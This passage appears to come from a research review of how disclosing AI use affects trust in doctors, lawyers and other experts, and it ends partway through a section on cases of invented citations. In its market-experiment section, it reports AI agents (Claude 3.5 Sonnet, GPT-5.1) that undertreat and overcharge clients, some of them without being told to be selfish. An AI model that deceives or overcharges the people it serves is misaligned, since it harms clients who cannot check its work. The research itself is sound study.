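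Participants often wrote that they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the second experiment also varied the order. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decisions | Doctor's trustworthiness | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Viewed AI highlighting alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
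| Judged first, then viewed AI highlighting | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Viewed an AI diagnosis alongside the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Judged first, then viewed an AI diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

Diagnostic AI no longer lowered trust when the doctor judged first. Trust was then slightly higher than without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Highlighting by AI raised trust significantly above the level without AI, whether the doctor or the AI went first. Disclosing AI use therefore doesn't always reduce trust in a doctor, even when people are told nothing about accuracy.

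Participants feared that an early suggestion from the AI would sway the doctor. One imagined a stressed doctor who read out the AI's recommendation to get through the day's work. Participants' trust changed in response to a real difference in how doctors work, since clinicians in an earlier experiment deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

But a doctor who forms a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is not necessarily more accurate. The Kenyan clinical officers saw AI Consult's alerts only after writing something, and they ignored much of its good advice. Patients who admire a doctor's independence may therefore trust a less accurate doctor more.

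In the comparison of orders, the doctor who judged first also told the patient her view before she looked at the AI's, so people may have valued her openness as well as her independence. About 13% of participants failed a question about the order. Schaffernak and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but including them gave the same pattern. A real patient anxious about his eyes could easily miss the order too.

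Trust also depends on whether a chatbot agrees with the doctor. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania State University study in which participants consulted an AI-powered doctor called Dr Alex, while a chatbot agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. Participants were more confident in the recommendation when the chatbot agreed, and when it disagreed they found the medicine more uncertain and the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr Alex humanlike. Laziness is a strange conclusion, because a doctor who merely copied the chatbot would never disagree with it.

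### Missing information, lost effort and lost legitimacy

One explanation for the penalty is that people who are told only that a doctor uses AI have to guess how good the tool is and how she uses it. They may guess that she is lazy, or that she needs help because she is not very good. Chen and Cui's results fit this explanation, since about two thirds of the fall in people's intention to see the doctor was associated with lower trust in the doctor as a professional. But Chen and Cui measured that trust rather than changing it, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

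People can also guess that using AI reflects well on a doctor. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports focus groups in which many patients saw AI use as a sign that a doctor was keeping up to date. One said she would think more highly of such a doctor, depending on what the software was for. In the experiment with the academic adviser, where people could see the AI confirm a correct schedule, they trusted an adviser who made no mistake about as much with AI as without it.

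But missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Longoni's participants knew that the computer was as accurate as the human and still avoided the computer. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the work. Doubts about diagnosis also don't easily explain the penalty for administrative AI, unless people suspected that a doctor who used AI for paperwork also used it elsewhere.

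A detailed disclosure can lower trust more than a brief one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed version listed what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Only this version lowered trust and subscriptions. The sample was small, and everyone read the articles without disclosure first, so some of the change may have come from the order. None of the details concerned accuracy, and a longer list of the AI's tasks may have made its role seem larger. Still, about two thirds of the readers preferred the detailed version.

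A second explanation is that people think experts who use AI make less effort. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people thought writers who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but did not trust the quality of the text any less. Clients have good reason to care about effort if it predicts good work, as it once did for job applications on Freelancer.com. But it is a poor guide if AI saves a doctor an hour of typing that she then spends with patients.

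Schilke and Reimann favour a third explanation, that AI use seems *illegitimate*, meaning it departs from how people think such work should be done. A student may feel that a professor owes him a personal reading of his essay, even if software would give the same grade. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* divides this loss of legitimacy into three parts: AI-assisted work seems less typical, less committed and less authentic. Since commitment is close to effort, the second and third explanations are hard to separate.

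Schaffernak and colleagues' result fits all three explanations. A doctor who makes her own judgment first gives the patient more information about her process, does more of the work herself and stays closer to the usual idea of a doctor. An experiment could help separate the explanations by describing a doctor who spends longer on each patient because she checks the AI's answer against her own. The penalty should disappear if people mainly object to the reduced effort, but remain if they think AI has no place in a diagnosis.

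### Whether trust should fall

Whether trust ought to fall depends on how good the doctor and her tool are together. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the four doctors in the earlier table are right 85% of the time on average, compared with 80% without it. If a patient hears that his doctor uses this tool but doesn't know which of the four kinds of doctor she is, his trust should rise by five percentage points.

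If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the average for the same four doctors is 70%, and the patient's trust should fall by ten points. A patient who doesn't know which of the two tools his doctor has should trust her less only if he thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that she has the better one. Learning only that a doctor uses AI can therefore justify more trust or less, depending on what the patient already believes about medical AI and the doctors who use it.

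The guess that only weak doctors need AI has become less reasonable as more doctors use it. Suppose that half of all doctors are weak. In 2023, when about 40% of American physicians used AI, all of those users could have been weak. Now that over 80% do, weak doctors can make up at most about 62% of users, and only if every weak doctor uses AI. Most of these experiments took place during that change, in 2024 and 2025.

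In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice, attributed to a human physician, to AI or to both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. Since the advice was the same, at least one group must have trusted it too much or too little. The experiments can't show which group, because people may have trusted the advice too much when it was attributed to a physician.

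Researchers often treat the loss of trust as a problem to solve. Reis and colleagues, for example, suggest that doctors explain why they use AI and emphasise its potential benefits for the patient. This would improve calibration if the AI made those doctors more accurate, but a doctor who did worse with AI could give the same explanation. Telling patients how often the doctor is right with and without the tool would be more useful, if someone had measured it.

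Few of these studies vary competence. Bracic and colleagues varied what people read about the AI's accuracy, and the MIT researchers varied the accuracy of the advice itself, but neither varied how competent an expert and her tool were together. A better test would vary both this joint competence and whether people are told about the AI. If disclosure lowered trust equally in good and bad pairs, people would be responding to the disclosure rather than to the quality of the advice.

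Some losses of trust can't be judged by whether the AI is accurate. If a client objects to concealment, or thinks that a professor should read essays himself, evidence of the AI's accuracy doesn't address his objection. His complaint concerns purpose, and he can make it while believing that the advice is correct. Questionnaires that combine competence, honesty and goodwill in one trust score make it hard to tell such a client from one who expects a wrong diagnosis.

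### What imagined doctors cannot show

The participants in these experiments were not ill and did not have to live with the result. They lost nothing by giving a fictitious doctor a lower rating, whereas a patient with a painful leg who wants a different doctor may have to wait weeks for another appointment. This may be one reason why willingness to follow advice often changed less than trust did. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people may also have followed the advice to be on the safe side, because the consultations in their study always ended with a worrying result. Disclosing AI use might matter more when a doctor says that nothing is wrong.

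The doctors were also strangers to the participants. Schaffernak and colleagues set their consultations in new clinics, or with a substitute for the regular doctor, so that feelings about real doctors would not affect the ratings. But in the focus groups on heart care, patients said that they judged their doctors by years of personal contact, whatever tools the doctors used. A mention of AI may therefore matter little to someone who has seen the same doctor for a decade, and more to someone reading an advertisement, which offers almost nothing else to judge by.

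A short description makes AI much more prominent than it would be in a real consultation. Participants also can't ask questions, whereas a patient can ask his doctor what the software found and whether she agreed with it. Her answer may matter more to him than learning that she used AI.

The participants were not typical patients either. Those in the German experiments were about 25 years old on average, and most of the American studies drew on online panels. The disclosure experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) were mostly about news, advertising and work, and came only from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. The penalty may also be temporary. Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether disclosure will seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and reliable.

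A clinic could test much of this by telling a random half of its patients that their doctor had used AI and recording what they did next. If it also audited its diagnoses, it could see whether the patients who went elsewhere had left the less accurate doctors.

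## Market experiments in which clients cannot check the expert

A client who doubts an expert's motives often can't tell from the outcome whether the doubt was justified. A man with a swollen calf may be walking comfortably a month after he starts taking blood thinners and still not know whether he had a clot or a strain that healed by itself. Economists call such services *credence goods*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines them as goods whose buyers can see afterwards how much they benefited but cannot judge whether they got what they needed.

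When a client cannot check an expert's work, she can exploit him in three ways. A doctor can *overtreat* a patient by prescribing blood thinners for a strain, *undertreat* him by sending him home to rest with a clot, or *overcharge* him by billing for a scan she never did. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. A few may have made honest mistakes, but such mistakes would not easily explain why dentists recommended needless treatment more often when the patient seemed to be of lower social standing.

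Market experiments turn this situation into a game played for money. The expert usually receives a perfect diagnosis, so a client who stays away doubts that she will use it for his benefit, not that she is competent. The game therefore tests the purpose basis of trust. It also measures reliance directly. Unlike someone who rates a fictitious doctor, the client loses money if he relies on a dishonest expert and misses a gain if he avoids an honest one.

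### The basic game

In Dulleck and colleagues' version, each client is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the expert knows which. A minor treatment costs her 2 points and fixes only a small problem, while a major treatment costs 6 and fixes either. She posts a price for each treatment, and the client then decides whether to come. If she solves his problem, he receives 10 points minus what she charges. If she doesn't, he receives nothing and still pays. If he stays away, he earns 1.6 points.

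Dulleck and colleagues ran the game with 936 students under different rules. In the simplest markets, clients could neither choose between experts nor recognise them later. Clients and experts traded about half the time in these markets, and experts undertreated more than half of the clients with big problems. A *liability* rule, which forced experts to solve the client's problem, raised the rate of trade above 80%. It also raised efficiency, the share of possible gains that players achieved, from below 20% to above 80%.

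A *verifiability* rule, which let clients see which treatment they had received, had almost no effect by itself. In theory it should have worked as well as liability, because experts could have attracted clients by setting prices that made both treatments equally profitable, but most set prices that made undertreatment more profitable. Even with no rules, 27% of experts gave every client the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

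### AI that decides for the expert

Erlei (2025) added generative AI to this game in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Four experts competed for four clients, whom they met only once. In some markets an AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set the prices, chose the treatments and decided what to charge, and a human expert kept the earnings. Its instructions included an objective, such as maximising the expert's income or the combined income of expert and client.

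With no rules in force, the selfish AI posted prices of 3 for the minor treatment and 5 for the major one. It then gave everyone the minor treatment and charged them for the major one. The AI whose goal was to raise combined income posted prices of 4 and 8, and generally treated and charged honestly. The table shows one round with each AI.

| Client's problem | Selfish AI (prices 3 and 5) | AI that maximises combined income (prices 4 and 8) |
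|---|---|---|
| Small | Minor treatment, charges 5. Client gains 5, expert gains 3. | Minor treatment, charges 4. Client gains 6, expert gains 2. |
| Big | Minor treatment, charges 5. Client loses 5, expert gains 3. | Major treatment, charges 8. Client gains 2, expert gains 2. |
| **Average** | **Client 0, expert 3** | **Client 4, expert 2** |

A client who sees only the prices will find the selfish AI more attractive. An honest expert who charged 3 and 5 would leave him with 6 points on average, so he should accept the offer if he thinks the chance that the expert is honest is more than about 27% (1.6 ÷ 6). His choice therefore indicates how much he trusts the expert, but only roughly, because people more willing to take risks also went to experts more often.

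With human experts and no rules, 66% of clients went to an expert, and about 30% of those experts intended to cheat at least one of their four clients. When clients had read that an AI would act for the expert, and so knew it might be a selfish type, between 44% and 50% went. They were right to be warier, since the selfish AI cheated whenever it could. But clients who accepted its offer of 3 and 5 earned nothing on average, so many of them still trusted it too much.

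Erlei then let human experts choose whether to hand their decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Clients always saw who had done so. In some markets the AI always had a selfish objective, and in others the expert chose the objective. Clients saw the objective in half of the markets of each kind. The table gives the results for markets without liability or verifiability. Efficiency is total income as a share of the maximum possible.

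| AI's objective | Visible to clients? | Clients who went to an expert | Average client income | Average expert income | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always selfish | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |

A small majority of the experts who could choose an objective for their AI picked one that took the client's income into account. When objectives were hidden, clients couldn't respond to that choice, and about as many went to an expert as in the market where every AI was selfish. Their trust had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms. In the selfish market, clients earned less than the 1.6 points they would have had by staying away.

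Clients responded sensibly once they could see the objectives. Where experts had a choice, the share of clients who picked a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%. This is some of the clearest evidence that clients can adjust how much they rely on an expert based on the expert's purpose when they have reliable information about it.

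That information was unusually reliable because the experimenter guaranteed it. The experts also didn't know that clients might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick a generous objective to impress them. Erlei points out that in an ordinary market, a selfish expert could claim to have a considerate AI. Even a true statement of the objective may not predict what the AI does. In simulations with verifiability, an AI instructed to consider only fairness still undertreated about half of the clients with big problems.

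### Skilled experts who avoid the tool

The AI in these markets replaced the expert's judgement. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the family doctor's case, because its experts could rent a tool and then ignore it. The 300 participants were in groups of three experts and three clients. One expert in each group diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and the other two 50%. After ten rounds, each expert could rent a decision aid that raised accuracy to 90% if used correctly. Clients could see which experts had rented the aid, but not whether they followed it.

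The more skilled experts were much less likely to rent the aid. They were no less likely than the others to pay for an improvement in their own skill, so cost alone doesn't explain the difference. In a follow-up experiment, the difference came from skilled experts who thought clients would see renting the aid as a sign of weakness. With only one round left, and so no reputation to build, skilled and unskilled experts rented the aid about equally often.

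A client may be right to infer that an expert who works without the aid is more skilled, but that expert could still be the worse choice. A weaker expert who follows the aid in a share *f* of cases, and her own judgement in the rest, is right 50% + 40% × *f* of the time. Once *f* exceeds 62.5%, she is more accurate than the skilled expert without the aid, who is right 75% of the time. The skilled expert gives up as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy by avoiding the aid to protect her reputation. The ultrasound study, in which people thought less of a technician who asked AI for help, suggests that real experts could also worry that using AI will harm their reputations.

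### When the clients are AI systems too

Clients who misjudge experts might do better to let an AI system choose for them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which a newer model, GPT-5.1, played both the experts and the clients. The AI experts undertreated and overcharged even when nobody had told them to be selfish. The dishonesty in Erlei's markets was therefore not limited to one older model or to agents instructed to maximise income.

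As clients, the agents paid attention mainly to price. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, selfish experts soon cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost every client went to an expert. The experts kept undertreating nearly every client with a big problem. When clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds, four clients together earned 55 points over the whole game, compared with 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying away. When the experts had no stated objective, clients earned more if they could recognise them (184 points) than if they couldn't (103).

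Reputation therefore protects clients only if they act on what they learn. Human players seem to do this better than the AI clients. In the 2011 experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, undertreatment fell from 73% to 36% in competitive markets when clients could both recognise experts and verify their treatment. Erlei and Meub simulated only 15 markets of each kind, and every agent ran on the same model, so other AI clients might be harder to exploit.

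### How far the game resembles a consultation

Unlike patients, the players in these games see a price list, know the odds that their problem is serious, and learn at once how much they earned from the exchange. They are also strangers, labeled "Player A" and "Player B" in the instructions, whereas a patient may have known his doctor for years. In Erlei's experiments, comprehension questions screened out about 60% of would-be participants, so those who remained probably understood the expert's incentives better than most patients do.

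Real experts may also be more or less honest than the participants who play them in experiments. In studies that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, medical students showed more concern for patients than other students, but professional car mechanics supplied more unnecessary services than other participants. The rate of cheating in a game is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a clinic. Comparisons between markets are more useful, because the same kinds of people faced the same payoffs and only the rules or the information changed.

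The biggest difference is that the games mostly leave out honest error. A client in Erlei's markets who knew the AI's objective knew nearly everything that mattered. But a patient who was certain of his doctor's good intentions would still need to know how often the doctor and the tool were right.

### A patient who consults his own AI

Clients can also bring AI to a real consultation. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers randomly offered a chatbot to patients who had booked an appointment online, usually about a day before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to 117 doctors, and about half of the patients were offered the chatbot. Another 62 doctors saw only patients who were not offered it, so that the researchers could check whether the 117 doctors changed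 how they treated all their patients.

The chatbot added a warning 88% of the time it mentioned antibiotics, but 95% of the time it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of being sued, since a bad drug recommendation could cost the developer a lot of money, while patients and hospitals pay for unnecessary tests. A more innocent explanation is that software that can't examine a patient has good reason to suggest a test before a drug.

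Treatment changed in the same direction as the advice. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. Total spending did not change detectably. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only these users, the share of their visits that ended in a prescription fell by about 27 points.

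The effects occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Doctors did not change how they treated patients who lacked the chatbot, so its influence seems to have come from what individual patients said or asked for. It is unclear whether the patients who had it were better off. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, but some of the prescriptions that these doctors did not write may have been useful. The results also do not necessarily show that doctors had been putting profit first, because their pay did not depend on drug sales.

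Patients who had been offered the chatbot also seemed to defer less to their doctors. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice completely, compared with about 90% of the others. But what patients said again differed from what they did, as hospital records showed no difference between the groups in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests.

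The survey result is weak because only 13% of patients responded. If 17% of the respondents in the chatbot group had used it, a fall of 5.5 points across the group would mean a fall of about 32 points among users. It seems more likely that users were keener to answer the survey, or that the respondents in the two groups differed in other ways. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, however, satisfaction rose when a chatbot prepared a report for the specialist. A chatbot that helps the doctor may affect the relationship differently from one that gives the patient something to challenge the doctor with.

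### Whether the patient's AI is a real check

The patient's chatbot earns nothing from his treatment, so it can be a useful check on a doctor who does, but it is a weaker check on her AI tool. Chen and colleagues put the same patients' questions to six other language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers. All six recommended tests far more freely than medicines, and 92% to 99% of their mentions of tests carried no warning. If the doctor's tool leans the same way, it is only weak evidence for a scan that the patient's chatbot also recommends one.

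The models differed much more on medicines, which they recommended without a warning in 10% to 56% of mentions. Part of that range came from wording, since the researchers counted "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation. The researchers also measured how cautious the models were, but not how often different models made the same mistakes, so the results don't show how independent a patient's chatbot would be from a particular doctor's tool.

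What the patient should conclude depends heavily on whether his chatbot's errors are independent of those of his doctor's tool. Suppose the doctor always defers to a tool that is right 90% of the time about whether he has a clot, and the chatbot, which has less information about his leg, is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, his confidence in the doctor should rise to 97% when the chatbot agrees with her and fall to 69% when it disagrees. A disagreement gives him good reason to ask for another examination, though the doctor is still more likely to be right. If the chatbot simply reproduces the tool's answers, its agreement adds no evidence, just as a second doctor's agreement would add none if she deferred to the same tool.

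Telling the expert what the AI suggested can also backfire. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which undercover customers took computers to repair shops. Customers who guessed the fault correctly paid about the same as those who offered no guess, but those who guessed wrong paid twice as much. A wrong guess shows a dishonest expert that the client can't check her work, and it might mislead an honest one. A patient may therefore do better to describe his symptoms and hear the doctor's opinion before asking about any differences from his chatbot's answer.

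### What each remedy repairs

Liability mainly ensures that the expert solves the client's problem. Under Erlei's liability rule, 77% to 78% of clients went to an expert, whether human or selfish AI, because the expert's motives no longer affected whether the problem got solved. Clients still had reason to care about the bill, since the AI always charged the higher price. The rule also worked perfectly in the experiment, whereas a real patient has to prove negligence afterwards, and no rule can make a doctor cure a clot that she and her tool have both missed. If the patterns in the Chinese chatbot's advice do come from fear of lawsuits, liability can also lead a tool to recommend whatever is safest for its maker.

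Showing clients a tool's objectives restores their trust in its purpose. With a doctor's tool, it would help patients to know who pays its maker and what the maker has trained it to favour or avoid. Someone other than the maker would have to confirm these facts, much as certifiers vouched for accuracy in the experiment by Bracic and colleagues. A patient who learned that no drug company paid for the tool would have one less reason to distrust it, but would know no more about how often it was right.

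Reputation gives clients evidence of an expert's performance, from which they may infer the expert's purpose. It works best against undertreatment, because a client notices when his problem persists. It works less well against overtreatment, because an overtreated patient usually recovers and may praise the doctor. In the GPT-5.1 simulations, letting clients recognise experts often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly but increased overtreatment. The experiment with the rented aid found that reputation can also make skilled experts avoid a useful tool.

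A second opinion can restore trust in an expert's purpose or performance, depending on who gives it. A doctor who will not perform the treatment has no financial reason to recommend it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss separating diagnosis from treatment for this reason, but note that separation is wasteful where one expert can do both much more cheaply, as in surgery. If the second doctor uses the same software as the first, she can still expose a colleague who recommends needless operations for money, but she is less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

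None of these remedies helps much with trust in process. The verifiability rule comes closest, but it shows a client only which treatment he received, not how the expert used her tool to choose it.

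## Surveys and documented cases of undisclosed AI use

The remedies in the market experiments help only clients who know something about the expert or the tool. In surveys, few clients of doctors and lawyers recall anyone telling them that AI was involved in their case, although more professionals use it every year.

### How many professionals use AI

Estimates of how many physicians use AI depend a great deal on what a survey counts. Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, the American Medical Association asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who did not know which of these tools their practice offered. Without them, 72% used AI for at least one purpose. Doximity, an online network for American doctors, reports 94% from a survey of 3,151 physicians, but that figure includes physicians who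 were interested in AI as well as those who used it.

Doctors may also use AI more than they report. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, NBC News found that about 65% of American doctors used OpenEvidence in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters. Three months earlier, only 39% had told the American Medical Association that they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, which is much of what OpenEvidence does. Rapid growth may explain part of the gap, and some doctors may think of the tool as a search engine rather than AI.

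British family doctors reported much less AI use. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes a 2025 survey of 2,108 GPs. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) gives the figures as 28% using AI for any clinical work, including administration, and 8% for clinical decisions.

The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years before. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used the most popular specialist legal tool. The most common use was legal research, where an invented case does the most damage. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% use in a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

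*90% of management consultants use Gen AI in their daily tasks* takes its title from a LexisNexis survey. In its report on the industry, LexisNexis (2026) adds that 54% of consultants use tools without approval and 73% use personal tools for work. LexisNexis sells AI tools to professionals, so it benefits if AI use seems widespread. But consultants have little reason to falsely report unauthorised use, and some who break their firm's rules probably deny it in surveys.

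None of these surveys measured how often AI changed the advice. A lawyer who tidies up an email with ChatGPT and one who lets it choose her legal argument both count as users. Both may also be unaware of the AI built into their other software.

### How many clients hear about it

Four surveys asked clients what they remembered and what they wanted. AARP surveyed Americans aged 50 and over. Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports 243 responses to a survey by the Patients Association, a British charity. The Law Gazette describes a 2026 survey by Clio, a legal software company, of 500 members of the public and more than 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland. Financial Planning's *Clients put advisors on notice about sneaky AI use* covers a 2026 survey by the investment firm Janus Henderson of 1,000 Americans with at least $250,000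 to invest.

| Clients | What they recall | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Older Americans, about healthcare | 9% say a provider has explained that AI is part of their care | 9 in 10 say patients should have a right to know |
| British patients | 10% say someone clearly informed them | 71% call it very important to tell patients |
| British and Irish public, about lawyers | 7% of clients recall their lawyer disclosing AI use | 79% say lawyers should tell them |
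| Wealthy Americans, about financial advisers | 33% say their adviser discussed it | 79% would be upset if an adviser used AI and didn't mention it |

Lawyers in Clio's survey gave a very different impression, with 81% of firms saying they disclosed AI use "at least occasionally". Both answers can be accurate. If each of those firms told one client in ten, about 8% of all clients would hear about it. Clients also forget, especially if the disclosure was a sentence in a long contract. The State Bar of Texas' *Sample AI Disclosures for Attorney-Client Contracts* (2025) includes a clause stating that the firm "may use reputable artificial intelligence (AI) technologies" under a lawyer's supervision. A client who reads it learns that the firm may use AI in his case, but not whether it did or how often the AI is right.

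Other surveys of professionals suggest that many clients are told nothing about AI use. In *AI use and employee experience*, Runyon (2026) reports that half of the professionals surveyed had never discussed AI with clients. Four in ten law firm respondents to Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) said their firm never disclosed lawyers' AI use on bills, although a firm could still mention it elsewhere.

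### What clients believe and want

Clients may suspect that an expert uses AI even when nobody has told them. In March 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,093 British adults and asked half of them to guess what share of GPs say they use AI for clinical decisions. The median guess was 39%, whereas 8% of GPs had reported doing so the year before. Yet 83% of respondents said that, as far as they knew, no healthcare professional had ever used a chatbot in a consultation with them. They may have thought that other people's doctors used AI, or suspected that their own used it out of sight. In the United States, AARP found that only 19% of older adults believed their providers used AI, and six in ten didn't know.

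Most people say they want to be told when their health care provider uses AI, even for low-stakes tasks. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether a provider or their office should tell patients if AI is used for particular tasks. The share who said yes was 81% for making a diagnosis, 72% for taking notes and 56% for scheduling an appointment. Scheduling software is unlikely to harm anyone's health, so people seem to want disclosure for reasons beyond medical risk.

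People can easily say yes when a survey asks whether they want to be told about AI use. King's College London made the choice a little harder by offering the explicit option that "no notification is needed" and the health service should decide which tools to use. For a tool that suggests diagnoses, only 16% chose that option, while 63% wanted notice and the right to opt out, and 16% wanted notice alone.

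Far fewer people want to settle a disagreement between their doctor and a tool. If an approved AI system contradicted their doctor's diagnosis, 9% of the British sample would want to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves, while 55% would want a second doctor to review it and 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor. Their reluctance is sensible, since a patient who can't read a scan is poorly placed to judge between two readings of it.

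Interviews reveal doubts that survey questions miss. One patient in the Belgian study by Koshmanova and colleagues said he never asked a plumber which tools the plumber used, and felt the same about his doctor. Another wanted to know whether the doctor had used AI, because it would have influenced the doctor's opinion. The first patient thought of AI as equipment and the second as a source of advice. The same software can be either, depending on how the doctor uses it.

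Acceptance also depends on how ill people are. For *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, Duong, Plage and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in September 2025 with 34 adults in Queensland, Australia. Participants imagined themselves in four situations and rated their trust and expected benefit from 0 to 7. According to epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 in long-term care when it became less clear how AI and health data would be used and which organisations were involved. In short-term care, trust did not fall under similar uncertainty, and expected benefit rose from 5.2 to 6.0. Participants said that speed matters most when someone is acutely ill.

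Workshop participants generally accepted AI that informs a clinician, provided the clinician keeps control of the decision. The scenarios changed several things at once, so the workshops can't show how much openness alone mattered. One participant pointed out that a sick person asked about data will say "yes, yes, yes" to feel better. A patient's agreement in an emergency is therefore weak evidence that he would accept the same arrangement on an ordinary day.

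People seem to expect that a mention of AI will worry them unless it comes with an explanation. In AARP's survey, 27% said that knowing AI may be involved in their care lowers their trust, and 4% said it raises it. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that 63% of people would be more comfortable with software that writes up their appointment if they knew how it used their data. These are people's predictions of their own reactions, but they fit the experiments, in which mentioning AI without further detail usually lowered trust.

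Bracic and colleagues found that participants were no more willing to choose a visit when they knew nothing about an AI system's training data than when they read that the data came disproportionately from wealthy white men. Participants who read nothing about the data may have assumed it was just as biased, or participants may not have cared about that bias. If they assumed bias, a clinic with a well-tested tool loses trust by saying nothing about it.

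### Why experts say nothing

The clearest data on why people don't disclose AI use comes from researchers, who answer to journals and funders rather than clients. In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 75 of 110 researchers who used generative AI had not disclosed it. Of those 75, 60% said the use was too minor to mention, 56% did not think disclosure was necessary, and 19% were unsure how or where to disclose. Only 16% said they worried about how it would look, though the true share may be higher because people are reluctant to admit this.

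Doctors give similar reasons. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should know about the AI and be able to consent. Five saw no need as long as a radiologist reviewed the result, and compared AI to the image processing that patients never hear about. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used AI with patients said the patients did not know about it because the software ran in the background.

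Sometimes nobody is well placed to tell the patient that AI was used. A radiologist quoted by TechRound says that radiologists often never meet the people whose scans they read, and cannot remove the AI's interpretation from selected scans. The doctor who meets the patient may not know what software the radiology department uses.

Doctors also ranked new requirements to disclose AI use to patients last when the American Medical Association asked which of seven regulatory actions would most increase their trust in AI tools and their likelihood of adopting them. Clear liability rules came first. The question was about doctors' own trust, so the ranking is weak evidence of what they think they owe patients. In some interviews, doctors took openness for granted. A family doctor in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* said he would simply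 tell patients that he was using the tool to confirm what he suspected.

Patients often don't tell their physicians about their own AI use either. In the same American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients probably used AI, but only 8% said most of their patients disclosed it.

### Four cases that came to light

In February 2026, a company called Affable Avenue lost a lawsuit in New York because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, submitted invented citations and then submitted more after the court questioned him about them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed a default judgment, meaning the other side won without a trial. Courts usually punish the lawyer for such errors, so it was unusual for the client to lose the case over them.

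Affable Avenue relied on its lawyer to know the law and to check what he filed. It could have read the filings, but false citations look like real ones, and clients hire lawyers so they don't have to look up citations themselves. The errors surfaced because anyone with access to court records can find out whether a case exists. The client's trust was misplaced first in the lawyer's process, since he did not check his sources properly, and then in his performance.

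Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model.

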